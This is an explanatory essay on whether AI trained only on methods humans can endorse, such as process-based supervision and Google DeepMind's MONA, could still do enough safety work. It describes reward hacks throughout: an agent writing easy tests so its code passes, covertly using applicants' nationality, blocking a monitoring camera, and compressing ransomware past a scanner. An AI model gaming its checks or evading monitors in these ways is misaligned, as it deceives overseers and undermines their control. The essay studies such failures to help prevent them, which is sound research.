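# Whether AI limited to human-endorsable methods can do enough to reduce AI risk

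## What it means to limit an AI to methods humans can recognize

An AI system limited to human-endorsable methods uses only methods that competent people can recognize as good before seeing the results, based on the work itself and the system's explanation of it. Safety researchers have proposed such limits because a system allowed to do anything that scores well can deceive its overseers or tamper with the measure of its success. The limit rules out harmful strategies that nobody would have noticed, but also good strategies that nobody would have recognized as good. The question is whether a system limited in this way could still do the work that would make advanced AI less dangerous. That work is chiefly research on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people intend), defense against attacks, and checking that companies and states keep their agreements about AI.

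### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm then makes behavior that leads to high reward more likely. In a board game, the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After a win, the algorithm makes the moves that came before it more likely, including moves that looked pointless at the time. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want AI agents to learn this way over long stretches, since a step that does harm in the short term may still add to success in the long run. No human has to understand why a sequence of steps worked for the algorithm to reinforce it. The algorithm will therefore also reinforce reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

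Training of this kind is outcome-based supervision, which rewards whatever led to a good measured result. Process-based supervision rewards each step for being judged good, regardless of the result. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, the organization that built the research assistant Elicit, contrasts the two using the example of a literature review.

Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would do them good. Ought breaks the job into steps. The first is to specify the kind of iron and the benefit the person has in mind. The next is to search for candidate papers and check whether each one studied people like this person, reports a randomized trial or a pooled analysis of trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. The last is to discard the papers that fail and summarize what the rest show or, if none are left, to loosen the question and search again.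 A process-based trainer has a person, or a model trained on people's judgments, score each step on whether it was sensible at that point, so a sensible search is rewarded even if it finds nothing.

An outcome-based trainer ignores the steps. The system writes thousands of complete reviews using any method, and each review gets one score, which might come from readers' ratings or from how well the conclusion agrees with a large trial published later. If readers prefer reviews that leave out inconvenient studies, the system learns to leave them out. It also learns an odd way of selecting trials if that method really does pick out the ones whose results hold up. A process-based trainer would have lost this useful method, because a reviewer who saw no sense in it would have marked it down.

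Whether it is easier to judge an AI's results or its steps depends on the task. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Process Oversight* gives the example of chip design, where anyone can measure a finished chip's area and power consumption, but judging each step of its layout takes an expert. For long-range forecasts and policy decisions, the true result arrives decades later or never, as Ought points out, so people can judge only the steps.

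Feedback on steps can even make a system better at its task, since it shows where a solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained models to grade solutions to mathematics problems, using between 1 and 200 sample solutions per problem. Models trained on labels for each step did clearly better, at every amount of data, than models trained on labels for whole solutions. Some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and a check of the final answer counts those as good. This advantage may not hold for harder work. Competent people can tell whether a step in such mathematics is valid, so step labels don't reject good ideas that people fail to recognize. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a DeepMind paper, predicts that the two kinds of feedback will agree more closely in mathematics than in other fields.

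Where humans know less, Silver and Sutton expect process-based supervision to limit performance. They call an expert's judgment of an action before its consequences are known "human prejudgement", and write that an agent trained on it "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". In their example, a person who eats a cake gives more useful feedback than an expert who reads the recipe. The useful ability lost by accepting a safety restriction is often called the alignment tax.

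*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks relies on outcome rewards alone. At OpenAI this is partly deliberate. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that it rewards its reasoning models for results and tries to leave the written reasoning before them unscored, so that training gives the models no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. This is compatible with process-based supervision, because an overseer can score the steps that a system proposes and defends without scoring its scratch work. Having a model write out its reasoning does not make training process-based, and every method in the DeepMind comparison did so, including the outcome-based ones. Scoring each step is not enough either if the person giving the scores just looks up how the step turned out.

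### Five grades of endorsability

Proposals differ in how fully people must be able to recognize a method as good. Five grades cover the range, and the review of iron supplements can illustrate all of them.

1. A human would have done it. The system searches a medical database for randomized trials of iron tablets.
2. A human sees its merit in advance once the system has explained it. The system proposes to look at trials in blood donors, because donors lose a known amount of iron and the effect of a tablet is easier to measure in them. The reviewer had not thought of this, and agrees.
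3. A human sees its merit in advance with help from other AI systems. The system wants to discount six trials for a statistical flaw that the reviewer cannot follow, and a second system breaks the argument into pieces small enough to check.
4. A human can only check the result. The system reports that two trials counted the same patients. Nobody knows what led it to compare them, but anyone can lay the two tables side by side.
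5. Only observed success speaks for it. The system ignores certain papers for reasons no one can state, and its past reviews have held up better than the experts' reviews.

The strict version of the limit allows methods up to grade 2, and more generous versions also allow grade 3. This is a large difference, because the generous versions are only as safe as the AI systems that help the reviewer. A compromise would also allow grade 4 when a person or a trusted program can confirm that the output is correct. Pure outcome-based training allows every grade.

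*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes the strategies that human experts can understand as lit by a spotlight. Research on scalable oversight tries to widen the spotlight by giving human judges better tools. The paper's own training method is meant to keep the system inside the spotlight by rewarding each step only for its immediate reward and an overseer's advance approval. The method would allow the system to argue for a step before the overseer scores it. That makes grade 2 achievable, but it also gives the system more opportunity to make a bad step look good.

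### Where Move 37 falls

The standard example of a method humans can't recognize comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, with training strengthening whatever won (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). Professional commentators thought its move 37 in the second game against Lee was a blunder, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

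DeepMind's data put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, according to a post Google published after the match. The figure shows only that the move was rare, though people often quote it as evidence that the move was beyond humans. The same post gives the same odds for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game. A surprising move can still be endorsable. Move 37 falls outside the limit because strong players could not see its purpose even when they were looking at it. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained on human approval would have found the move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

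Move 37 was at grade 5 on the scale above when AlphaGo played it. The win was easy to confirm, but it did not prove the move correct, since AlphaGo might have won without it. The evidence for the move was AlphaGo's record. Fan Hui, the European champion, had spent months playing against AlphaGo and advising its makers. He found the move strange at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. For him it was perhaps a grade 2 move, although he knew AlphaGo had made it and so had good reason to look for its merit.

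How a method is graded depends on who judges it and what they have already learned. Other players came to regard the move as brilliant after the game, and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, found strategies that changed how people play. A method outside the limit one year may fall within it some years later, if people have time to study it.

Go is also unusual in that its rules define winning completely, so a strategy that reliably wins is good even if nobody understands it. In most other work, the score only approximates what people want. A strategy that scores very well but that nobody understands may be a discovery, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that humans can in general tell which. Their argument for the limit rests much more on that doubt than on any claim that incomprehensible strategies are usually bad.

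### Scale and insight

A system is superhuman in scale if it uses methods humans understand but is faster, runs in more copies or never tires. It is superhuman in insight if it has ideas, or makes judgments, whose merit humans cannot see in advance. The limit rules out only superhuman insight. For example, a system could read every paper ever published on iron in one night and answer the same few questions about each. No team of reviewers could do that, but the system would still be within grade 1. Human approval need not slow the system down much either, because people can give it during training and then let the system work at its own pace.

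OpenAI's researchers now get 3.1 days of machine work for each day they work themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (September 2026). This figure measures only the amount of work. Some of that work may use methods that nobody at the company would have endorsed beforehand, and an AI limited to methods humans can recognize couldn't use them.

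In practice, the two kinds of superiority, scale and insight, often occur together. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system, which is an advantage of scale. Silver and Sutton add that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, which is an advantage of insight. People can accept this kind of insight because a program checks the proofs.

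Scale can also turn into insight as steps accumulate. A person may approve each of ten thousand steps and still not know what the whole plan will do. This is why Ought considers the fundamental problem for process-based systems to be splitting long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Even if a task is split cleanly, CeSIA points out, the plan may do harm as a side effect that the system never considered. No step would then contain bad reasoning for a reviewer to catch, so the reviewer would have to foresee the harm unaided.

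A limit on methods differs from a limit on capability, which would restrict both scale and insight. *People must remain in control of the future*, published by the leading AI company OpenAI on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What "enough" depends on

Whether endorsable methods are enough depends on the task. The quality of a review of iron supplements doesn't depend on what other AIs can do, but success in defending a power grid also depends on the strength of rival or hostile systems. Pachocki describes current models as becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open ones that anyone can download, to approach the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Defenders who use only endorsable methods may therefore face attackers without that restriction.

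Whether a method does enough also depends on how much time is available. OpenAI has adopted the phrase "defenders window" from its president, Greg Brockman, for a limited period in which the best AI can help defenders. A method that would take ten years to secure the world's software is of little use if the window closes in two. It also depends on how much risk people will accept, since work that is good enough for someone who accepts a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe may fall far short for someone who insists on one in a thousand.

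A careful developer faces two risks, and reducing one can increase the other. Action risk is the danger from the developer's own AI, which may have aims the developer did not intend. Inaction risk is the danger from what others build if the developer holds back. Pachocki raises both. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defenses against other AI, but he also believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

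The limit on methods is meant to reduce action risk. It adds to inaction risk to the extent that the lost capability leaves the careful developer slower or weaker than the job requires. Whether the limit removes more risk than it adds is a separate question from whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A developer might find that keeping the limit is safer than dropping it, but that the world is still in serious danger from everyone who never adopted it. In that case, no training method that one developer chose would be enough, and the others would have to slow down too.

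## What an AI trained only on human approval can and cannot learn

How much the limit weakens an AI depends on how a developer imposes it. The most precisely specified method is MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025. Training is myopic in that it never credits a step with anything that happens afterward, but the overseer who scores the step does consider what will follow. The AI therefore learns long-range planning through the overseer's judgment, and training cannot systematically reinforce a plan whose merit the overseer cannot foresee.

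### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At step i the AI is in a situation sᵢ, takes an action a and receives a reward r. Training moves the AI toward the action with the largest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E{ γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … }

where the sum runs to the end of the task. E stands for the expected value, since nobody knows in advance how the later steps will go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Because later rewards are in the sum, training can reinforce an action that earns nothing itself but sets up a large reward ten steps on.

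MONA moves the AI toward the action with the largest value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to, so neither term depends on what happens after step i.

Suppose an AI has to write tests for a program and then write the program. It can write thorough tests or easy ones, both correct, and an overseer who checks only for correctness gives either kind a reward of 0.1. The program then earns the fraction of the tests it passes, say 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with easy ones. If γ is 1, the rewards in ordinary training total 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for easy ones, which pushes the AI toward easy tests. Under MONA, only the overseer's 0.1 counts at the first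 step, so training pushes the AI toward neither kind. It doesn't favor thorough tests because the overseer never scored thoroughness.

Both calculations use the same scores for the same steps, so process-based supervision alone does not have MONA's effect. If a developer scores every step but adds up the scores over the whole task, the AI can still learn to take an early step that makes later steps score better. MONA requires both a suitable source for the scores and a rule that later scores never count toward earlier steps.

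An AI trained this way can end up better than the expert who oversees it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point if the approval for an action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn from the situation the action leads to. For example, suppose a chess player can say, for any position, how often they would go on to win from it. If they consider every legal move and pick the one that leads to the best position by that estimate, they will do at least as well as when they play by habit, whereas an AI that imitates them only learns the habit.

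The proof assumes that the overseer's estimates are accurate. A real overseer will overrate some actions, and an AI trained to find highly rated actions will tend to find those. So the theorem shows that, in principle, approval does not limit an AI to the expert's level. How far a real AI would exceed that level depends on how accurate the overseer's estimates are in situations the overseer has never faced.

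### Which reward hacks still pay

A reward hack is multi-step when it needs at least two steps that only work together. For example, an AI might write easy tests and then write a program that passes only easy tests. A single-step hack earns its reward immediately, as when a chatbot tells a user what the user wants to hear.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain the difference. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these chains extend through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent gains by arranging the future to its advantage. Under MONA, the chains end at the current step's reward and approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by weakening a test or blinding a sensor that matters only later, but it still gains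 by making the current step look better to the overseer than it is.

They illustrate this with an AI that a company trains to make money using a computer. The AI discovers it can earn money by emailing ransomware to people. Nobody foresaw this, but the company scans all outgoing code and catches it. If the company now trains the AI against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra approval, because an overseer who hasn't anticipated the trick has no reason to think compression helps.

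Single-step hacks are still possible. The MONA paper reports one in its own programming task, where the AI could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. According to the paper, such hacks should be easier to spot because a single step gives the AI less room to hide anything. Each step should therefore be small enough that overseers can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. A weak AI might be allowed quite long steps, but the paper acknowledges that a strongly superhuman one may need very short steps, and nobody knows how short.

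MONA also removes only the incentive for long-term hacks that comes from reinforcement learning. An AI might still pursue such a hack because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. It might also stumble into one whose first step happens to look good to the overseer for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, but they don't guarantee that MONA prevents them.

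### Six ways to form approval

"Approval" covers several arrangements, which differ in how much they depend on what happens when the AI acts. Farquhar and colleagues describe six, from the safest to one that is equivalent to ordinary training. In the review of iron supplements, for example, the AI might propose writing to the scientists who ran an old trial to ask for their raw data.

1. The overseer imagines finishing the review personally and asks whether the raw data would help. This is very safe but restrictive, since an overseer who can't analyze raw data will see no use for it.
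2. The overseer asks whether the data would help, given that the AI will do the rest of the work. The overseer need not be able to carry out the plan, only to see why the step is useful.
3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on how the review will turn out.
4. The overseer finishes the review in a realistic simulation, or in reality, and bases the approval on how well it goes.
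5. The AI finishes the review in a simulation, and the overseer bases the approval on the result.
6. The AI finishes the review in the real world, and the final score comes back as approval for the earlier step.

The authors expect the second form to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. This form corresponds to grade 2 on the scale of endorsability.

The third form allows more good strategies, but it can also lead the overseer to reward a hack unknowingly. For example, people betting on how well a loan-approval system will score might notice that it secretly passes along applicants' nationality, correctly predict a high score, and bet accordingly. The overseer would see only the high price and reward the system. With the fourth form, the AI can gain by nudging the overseer into unknowingly completing a hack. The fifth gives up most of MONA's benefit, although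 the AI has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulation leaves out. The sixth is ordinary reinforcement learning.

A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to move down this list, because each form tends to produce higher scores than the one before it, though some of the increase may come from hacks.

### Three experiments and a replication

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three small tasks designed to contain a multi-step hack. In each task, they trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and one with MONA, using identical rewards.

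In the first task, programming, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In one step it wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much they covered. In the next step it wrote the program, and its reward depended mainly on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Gemini was already so good at such problems that training could improve it little, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds, so the runs differed only by chance. The ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA's agent earned less reward but wrote better programs, although it too had tried writing easy tests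 during training.

In the second task, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application from the rewritten text alone. A fixed copy of the model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. They trained each agent with five seeds, then changed only the nationality on each application to see whether performance fell. The ordinary agent covertly used nationality, while MONA's agent did not and scored about as well as an agent can without that information.

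The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid and involves no language model. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an honest agent scores once. A hacking agent first pushes a box in front of the camera and then gets both boxes into the hole. The researchers directly computed the best behavior for agents that looked different numbers of steps ahead. The fully myopic agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera.

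The researchers also used this task to vary the quality of the approval. They began with perfect approval, calculated from an agent that already behaved as intended, and added random noise. With more noise, the myopic agent failed more often. Even with a lot of noise, though, they could find a middle setting that gave good performance without hacking, in which the agent looked a few steps ahead and relied on approval beyond that. A developer could therefore make up for a mediocre overseer by allowing some ordinary planning, though this would be somewhat less safe. The developer would have to guess where hacking begins in a real task, whereas the researchers could see this on a small grid.

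A further experiment on the loan task showed how easily the protection fails. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with a simulated outcome. After the agent rewrote an application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the rewrite. This is close to the fourth form of approval. The score looked reasonable, but it made the agent's reward depend on the outcome again. Although the agent was still myopic, it learned to describe applicants more or less favorably depending on their nationality, and this tone influenced the frozen model's decisions.

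A March 2026 replication, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), reran the direct calculation. It also confirmed a contrast between ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA in a version of the task where neural networks learn by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA ended with 0.0% and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These percentages come from data the original team released, so they are a check of the published result, not independent evidence for it.

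Heath's new contribution was to replace the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two was the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training was very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that can do very little can hardly hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The low success rate is equally weak evidence that learned approval severely limits an agent, since longer training might have raised it.

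None of these experiments measures how much performance MONA would lose on valuable work. In the programming task, MONA improved performance overall because the hack it prevented was worse than anything it gave up. In Camera Dropbox, the perfect approval came from an agent that already knew how to do the job. The experiments don't show how MONA performs when the overseer does not know how to do the job and the best available plan looks strange.

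### When a surprising plan is the better bet

Refusing such plans loses something only if they are likely enough to be sound. Suppose a familiar plan succeeds 50% of the time. A surprising plan has a measured success rate of 55%, but it may be a hack, in which case its real success rate is zero. If p is the probability that the surprising plan is sound, its real chance of success is 0.55 × p, which exceeds 0.50 only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Anyone less than 91% sure that the plan is sound should prefer the familiar one, so they lose nothing if a training method never finds the surprising plan.

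The threshold rises if a hack does harm. If a hack does as much harm as five successes do good, the surprising plan is the better choice only when p is above 99%. Using methods that nobody understands to get modest improvements is therefore a poor choice when the measure of success is doubtful and failure would do serious harm.

But the threshold is the familiar plan's success rate divided by the surprising plan's measured rate, so it falls as the familiar plan gets worse. If the familiar plan works 5% of the time and the surprising one still has a measured rate of 55%, the surprising plan is the better bet once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who expects human-style methods to fail almost completely at a task should accept a good deal of doubt about the alternative, provided that a hack would be useless and not catastrophic.

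The value of p varies just as widely. In Go it is practically 1, because the rules define winning. In Camera Dropbox, ordinary training mostly found the hack, so a high score was a bad sign. People can raise p by studying a plan before they use it, and if they come to understand why it works, it becomes an endorsable method. But an AI trained only on approval may never propose the plan, so nobody can study it.

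### Byrnes's case that the cost could be unlimited

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, discusses the idea later named MONA and accepts that it prevents training from gradually reinforcing harmful behavior that nobody noticed. But Byrnes expects familiar plans to be very bad once the work is ambitious enough, and thinks there could be no limit to the capability lost, in the sense that an advanced AI trained this way might never accomplish anything important.

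In the version Byrnes considers, the AI thinks in isolation for as long as it likes and then proposes a step. Overseers audit a sample of the proposals without carrying them out, and the audit scores are the only training signal. The AI therefore has no reason to care how the project turns out. Even a lazy employee cares a little about what happens after sending an email, if only because an angry reply makes more work. This AI would care only about how the email looked to an auditor before it was sent, so any usefulness in its work has to come from the auditor's ability to recognize useful work.

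Byrnes doubts that ability for three reasons. The first is that auditors lack context. An AI working on an aircraft might suggest asking the company that makes the bolts how it heat-treats its steel. Whether this question is clever or a waste of time depends on the state of the whole design, which the AI has been working on and the auditor has not. Because nothing else pushes the AI toward useful steps, the auditor must not only recognize a good question but also rank it above the thousands or millions of similar-looking questions that would not help. Auditors could do this by repeating most of the project themselves, but then the AI would have saved them little work.

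The second concerns what the AI itself needs to find out. Suppose it asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure, since it may already know the answer and have learned that such requests score well. The auditor can ask whether a person in the AI's position would be unsure, but each knows things the other doesn't, the AI from working on the project and the auditor from past experience. Training will therefore produce requests for information that seem sensible to an auditor, and these will only partly overlap with requests for the information the AI needs. Byrnes regards this as a severe handicap because much of research consists of working out what one doesn't know and finding it out. Tools that could read an AI's uncertainty from its internal workings would remove the handicap, but a premise of the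 argument is that nobody has them.

The third difficulty is that auditors will reject well-reasoned steps that people cannot follow, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Byrnes thinks that long, careful audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. An AI's most capable reasoning may also have no explanation that is both faithful and readable.

MONA's authors concede the third point almost entirely, and think the loss a reasonable price where nobody can tell excellent strategies from harmful ones.

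Their paper offers a partial answer to the problem of context. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so an auditor need not be able to do the project. The AI can also explain its proposal before the auditor judges it. Because overseers score the AI during training and not every time someone uses it, they can put a great deal of effort into a score, even commissioning a research project on whether one step was wise. Mistakes also need not accumulate, since an overseer who approves a useless question to the bolt supplier can still approve dropping the matter once the answer turns out not to help. This reply works best for projects made of many small, reversible steps, and much less well for a project whose direction depends on a few judgments that only someone immersed in it could make.

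The argument about information is stronger when the information costs more. If the AI already knew the laser rule, the developer has wasted $225, and a developer who readily approves cheap requests would lose little. The problem becomes serious when the AI asks for a month of computing time to run one experiment out of hundreds it could have proposed. Choosing experiments well is a large part of alignment research, so Byrnes's second argument matters more for that work than the laser example suggests.

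Byrnes notes that all three assume advanced AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, with an internal model of the world, somewhat as a human brain learns over a lifetime. He says the conclusion may not carry over to language models, and thinks training only on approval might not have made the systems of 2023 any less capable, and might even have made them more capable. A language model learns from text how engineers and scientists run projects before anyone trains it on approval, so it can already produce competent proposals, including sensible requests for information. Training on approval then only has to select among competent proposals, which is far easier than creating competence from nothing. But developers have greatly expanded the reinforcement learning that comes after this initial training since 2023, and the more of its ability an AI gets that way, the closer it comes to the kind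 of system Byrnes had in mind.

One of MONA's authors wrote in 2025 that developers could use the method in real products almost immediately, since setting it up had been about as hard as setting up ordinary reinforcement learning. This was in the discussion of *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, Open Philanthropy's guide for grant applicants. The author agreed that MONA makes an AI less capable and that nobody knows by how much. By far the biggest open question was how to provide approval that makes the AI perform well, and the author knew of no one who had tried to answer it. The author also thought that developers who first try MONA after ordinary training has caused trouble will probably get a bad system, so they need to practice using it earlier.

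Another participant doubted that the loss of capability was worth accepting for the AI systems likely to do most safety research. The participant argued that these systems probably won't have long-term hacks that are both invisible and dangerous, so developers should put their safety effort elsewhere, for example into using weaker models where possible. The MONA author replied with a hypothetical case in which the method's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Ordinary training might teach a coding AI to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. The errors appear months later, and the company blames bad luck. An AI trained with MONA would not have this habit, and the company would eventually notice that the AI's code caused fewer bugs. The apparent loss of capability would then have come from a faulty measurement. The case resembles what happened in the programming experiment.

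### Comparisons of process and outcome training

Early comparisons seemed to show that supervising a model's reasoning steps does not reduce its performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics. The grader trained on steps increased its lead over the one trained on final answers as the number of candidate solutions grew.

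That result is now mostly of historical interest. It came from comparing two graders that chose among finished solutions, not two AI agents trained with the two kinds of reward. It also could not have revealed the loss that Byrnes describes, because people can check every step in mathematics. OpenAI itself wrote that nobody knew how far the finding would extend beyond mathematics.

The field then moved toward training on outcomes. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason well through reinforcement learning on outcomes, which many researchers had expected to be harder than learning from a score for every step. They worried that a single score at the end wouldn't show which decision was the mistake. If an AI makes twenty decisions in a row, with two options each time, there are about a million possible sequences. With a score for every step, it has only twenty small problems to solve.

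Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), prove that under standard assumptions, learning from final scores needs more data than learning from step scores by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, so the worry is exaggerated. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, twenty decisions would require up to 400 times as much data, far less than a million times. The main assumption, which learning from step scores also requires, is that the data include every relevant choice in every relevant situation often enough. Given such data, a learner can reweight whole sequences that have one score each and use them in place of sequences scored at every step. If step scores do better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms.

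The theorem weakens one argument for process-based supervision, which is that developers would adopt it anyway because models learn so much more efficiently with it. The theorem compares receiving the same reward in small pieces with receiving it as a total, so it doesn't measure what developers would give up by using MONA. MONA's approval is a different reward because it reflects what an overseer expects, not what happens. When approval and the measured outcome disagree, either the overseer has missed a good idea or the measurement is wrong, and a theorem about the amount of data can't determine which.

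Jia and colleagues also show that developers can calculate ideal step scores from outcomes, which helps explain why the term "process reward" has become misleading. The score for a step is its advantage, meaning how much better the final result tends to be after that step than after the AI's usual choice at that point. Calculating it requires no human judgment. Farquhar and colleagues forbid this as a source of approval because it rewards whatever worked. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods for training agents that also combine step scores with information about results. One of them, HISR, uses hindsight to adjust its scores for segments of a task. Another, ARBOR, adds step scores to the base reward of an AI that searches for information. A developer can thus score every step and still be training an AI to use methods that no human would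 have endorsed.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* and Pachocki's account of OpenAI indicate that developers still train reasoning models mainly on outcomes in 2026. This does not show that developers tried MONA and found it too expensive. The researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it on the systems of 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended closer monitoring first, and MONA once monitoring is no longer enough, or earlier for any safety property so important that even rare, well-disguised failures are unacceptable.

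In the Open Philanthropy discussion, the MONA author proposed the experiment that would best show how much capability an AI loses when it is trained only on human approval. A team would take a hard task with many steps and no reliable measure of success, give the overseers the best available AI help in judging each step, and use MONA to train an agent on their approval. Byrnes's strongest claim would be wrong for language models if the agent did useful work, and would gain its first direct support if the agent produced only steps that looked useful.

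## The case that recognizable methods are enough

An AI trained only on human approval could lose a great deal of ability and still be good enough for the work that lowers the risk from advanced AI. How much loss is tolerable depends on what that work demands. The case that endorsable methods are enough has four premises:

1. The work resembles work that people already do.
2. It is short of labor more than of genius, and AI can multiply labor.
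3. An AI can find a new idea and then explain it, so an endorsable method need not be a familiar one.
4. Each generation of AI only has to help make the next, slightly stronger one safe.

These premises come from different authors, some of whom were not writing about limits on methods. If a task needs only more of the work people already do, familiar methods at large scale will be enough. The claims about explanation and small steps matter for tasks that need a new idea, and for making AI safe once it is far more capable than people.

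### Work that people already do

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described what a careful developer would want from a safe and powerful AI. Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that could build world-changing AI within a year. Magma would then have more than six months, but less than two years, before anyone else was likely to deploy something similar. It could use a safe AI in four ways:

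- Defense. Safe AI systems throughout the economy make it harder for dangerous ones of similar ability to cause trouble.
- Alignment research. Better methods let Magma build stronger AI safely, and Magma can share them with competitors.
- Coordination. AI helps companies and governments agree not to deploy unsafe systems, and helps them detect violations.
- Advice. AI works out plans, such as a design for an international agency together with the arguments for it.

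Security engineers, machine learning researchers, inspectors and policy analysts already do this kind of work. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats any safety work that people might have done as a candidate for AI labor. By that year, AI systems were already labeling the internal parts of other models, monitoring models' written reasoning for reward hacking, and searching transcripts for signs that a model was only pretending to be aligned. A person could do any of these jobs, though much more slowly.

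Defense fits the premise least well. Karnofsky's condition is that the safe systems, plus the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful as the less safe systems others might deploy. Because total power is what counts, a careful developer could make up for weaker methods by running more copies. But the power required rises whenever a rival improves, so Magma might have to meet the condition repeatedly.

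In their 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun give another reason to expect endorsable methods to suit this work. They compare tasks by how soon the results are known. A company learns within minutes whether a video kept people watching or a message persuaded them, and a laboratory can soon test whether a new molecule is toxic, so developers can collect plenty of results and train an AI to do better than people. They think collecting results ranges from expensive to impossible for forecasts over decades, public policy, long-term planning and alignment research. If developers rely on outcome-based supervision alone, AI may become very good at persuasion and at designing poisons before it can help much in deciding how to deal with either.

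People already trust a good deal of work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, although they had never launched one before. Archeologists date the oldest stone tools using minerals in the surrounding sediment that preserve a record of the Earth's magnetic field, and they cannot look up the true age afterward. So people can do difficult work well without having results to check it against.

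This argument shows that process-based supervision can work where results are missing, but not that it would work as well as training on results. An AI trained on results in mathematics and programming might carry its skills over to policy or alignment research, and might then outperform an AI trained only on approval. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge what they call a bitter lesson from computer vision and language processing, where researchers replaced systems made of meaningful parts with systems that learned the whole task from data and did much better. Those fields had plenty of measurable results, so the lesson may not extend to thirty-year forecasts. Stuhlmüller and Byun also think the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based when transformative AI arrived, even with small amounts of training on outcomes.

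Byrnes most directly challenges the claim that the work is human-like, arguing that an AI trained only on approval has no stake in whether the project succeeds, so it may do the same tasks as a human researcher and still get much worse results.

### More labor than genius

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that making superintelligence safe could take an enormous amount of work in a short time. Carlsmith worries about a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. If safety research still depends on a few people while this happens, it will probably fall behind. A second loop could counter the first. Safe AI would improve alignment methods, risk estimates and the ability to hold development back, and these improvements would make it safe to use more capable AI for the same purposes.

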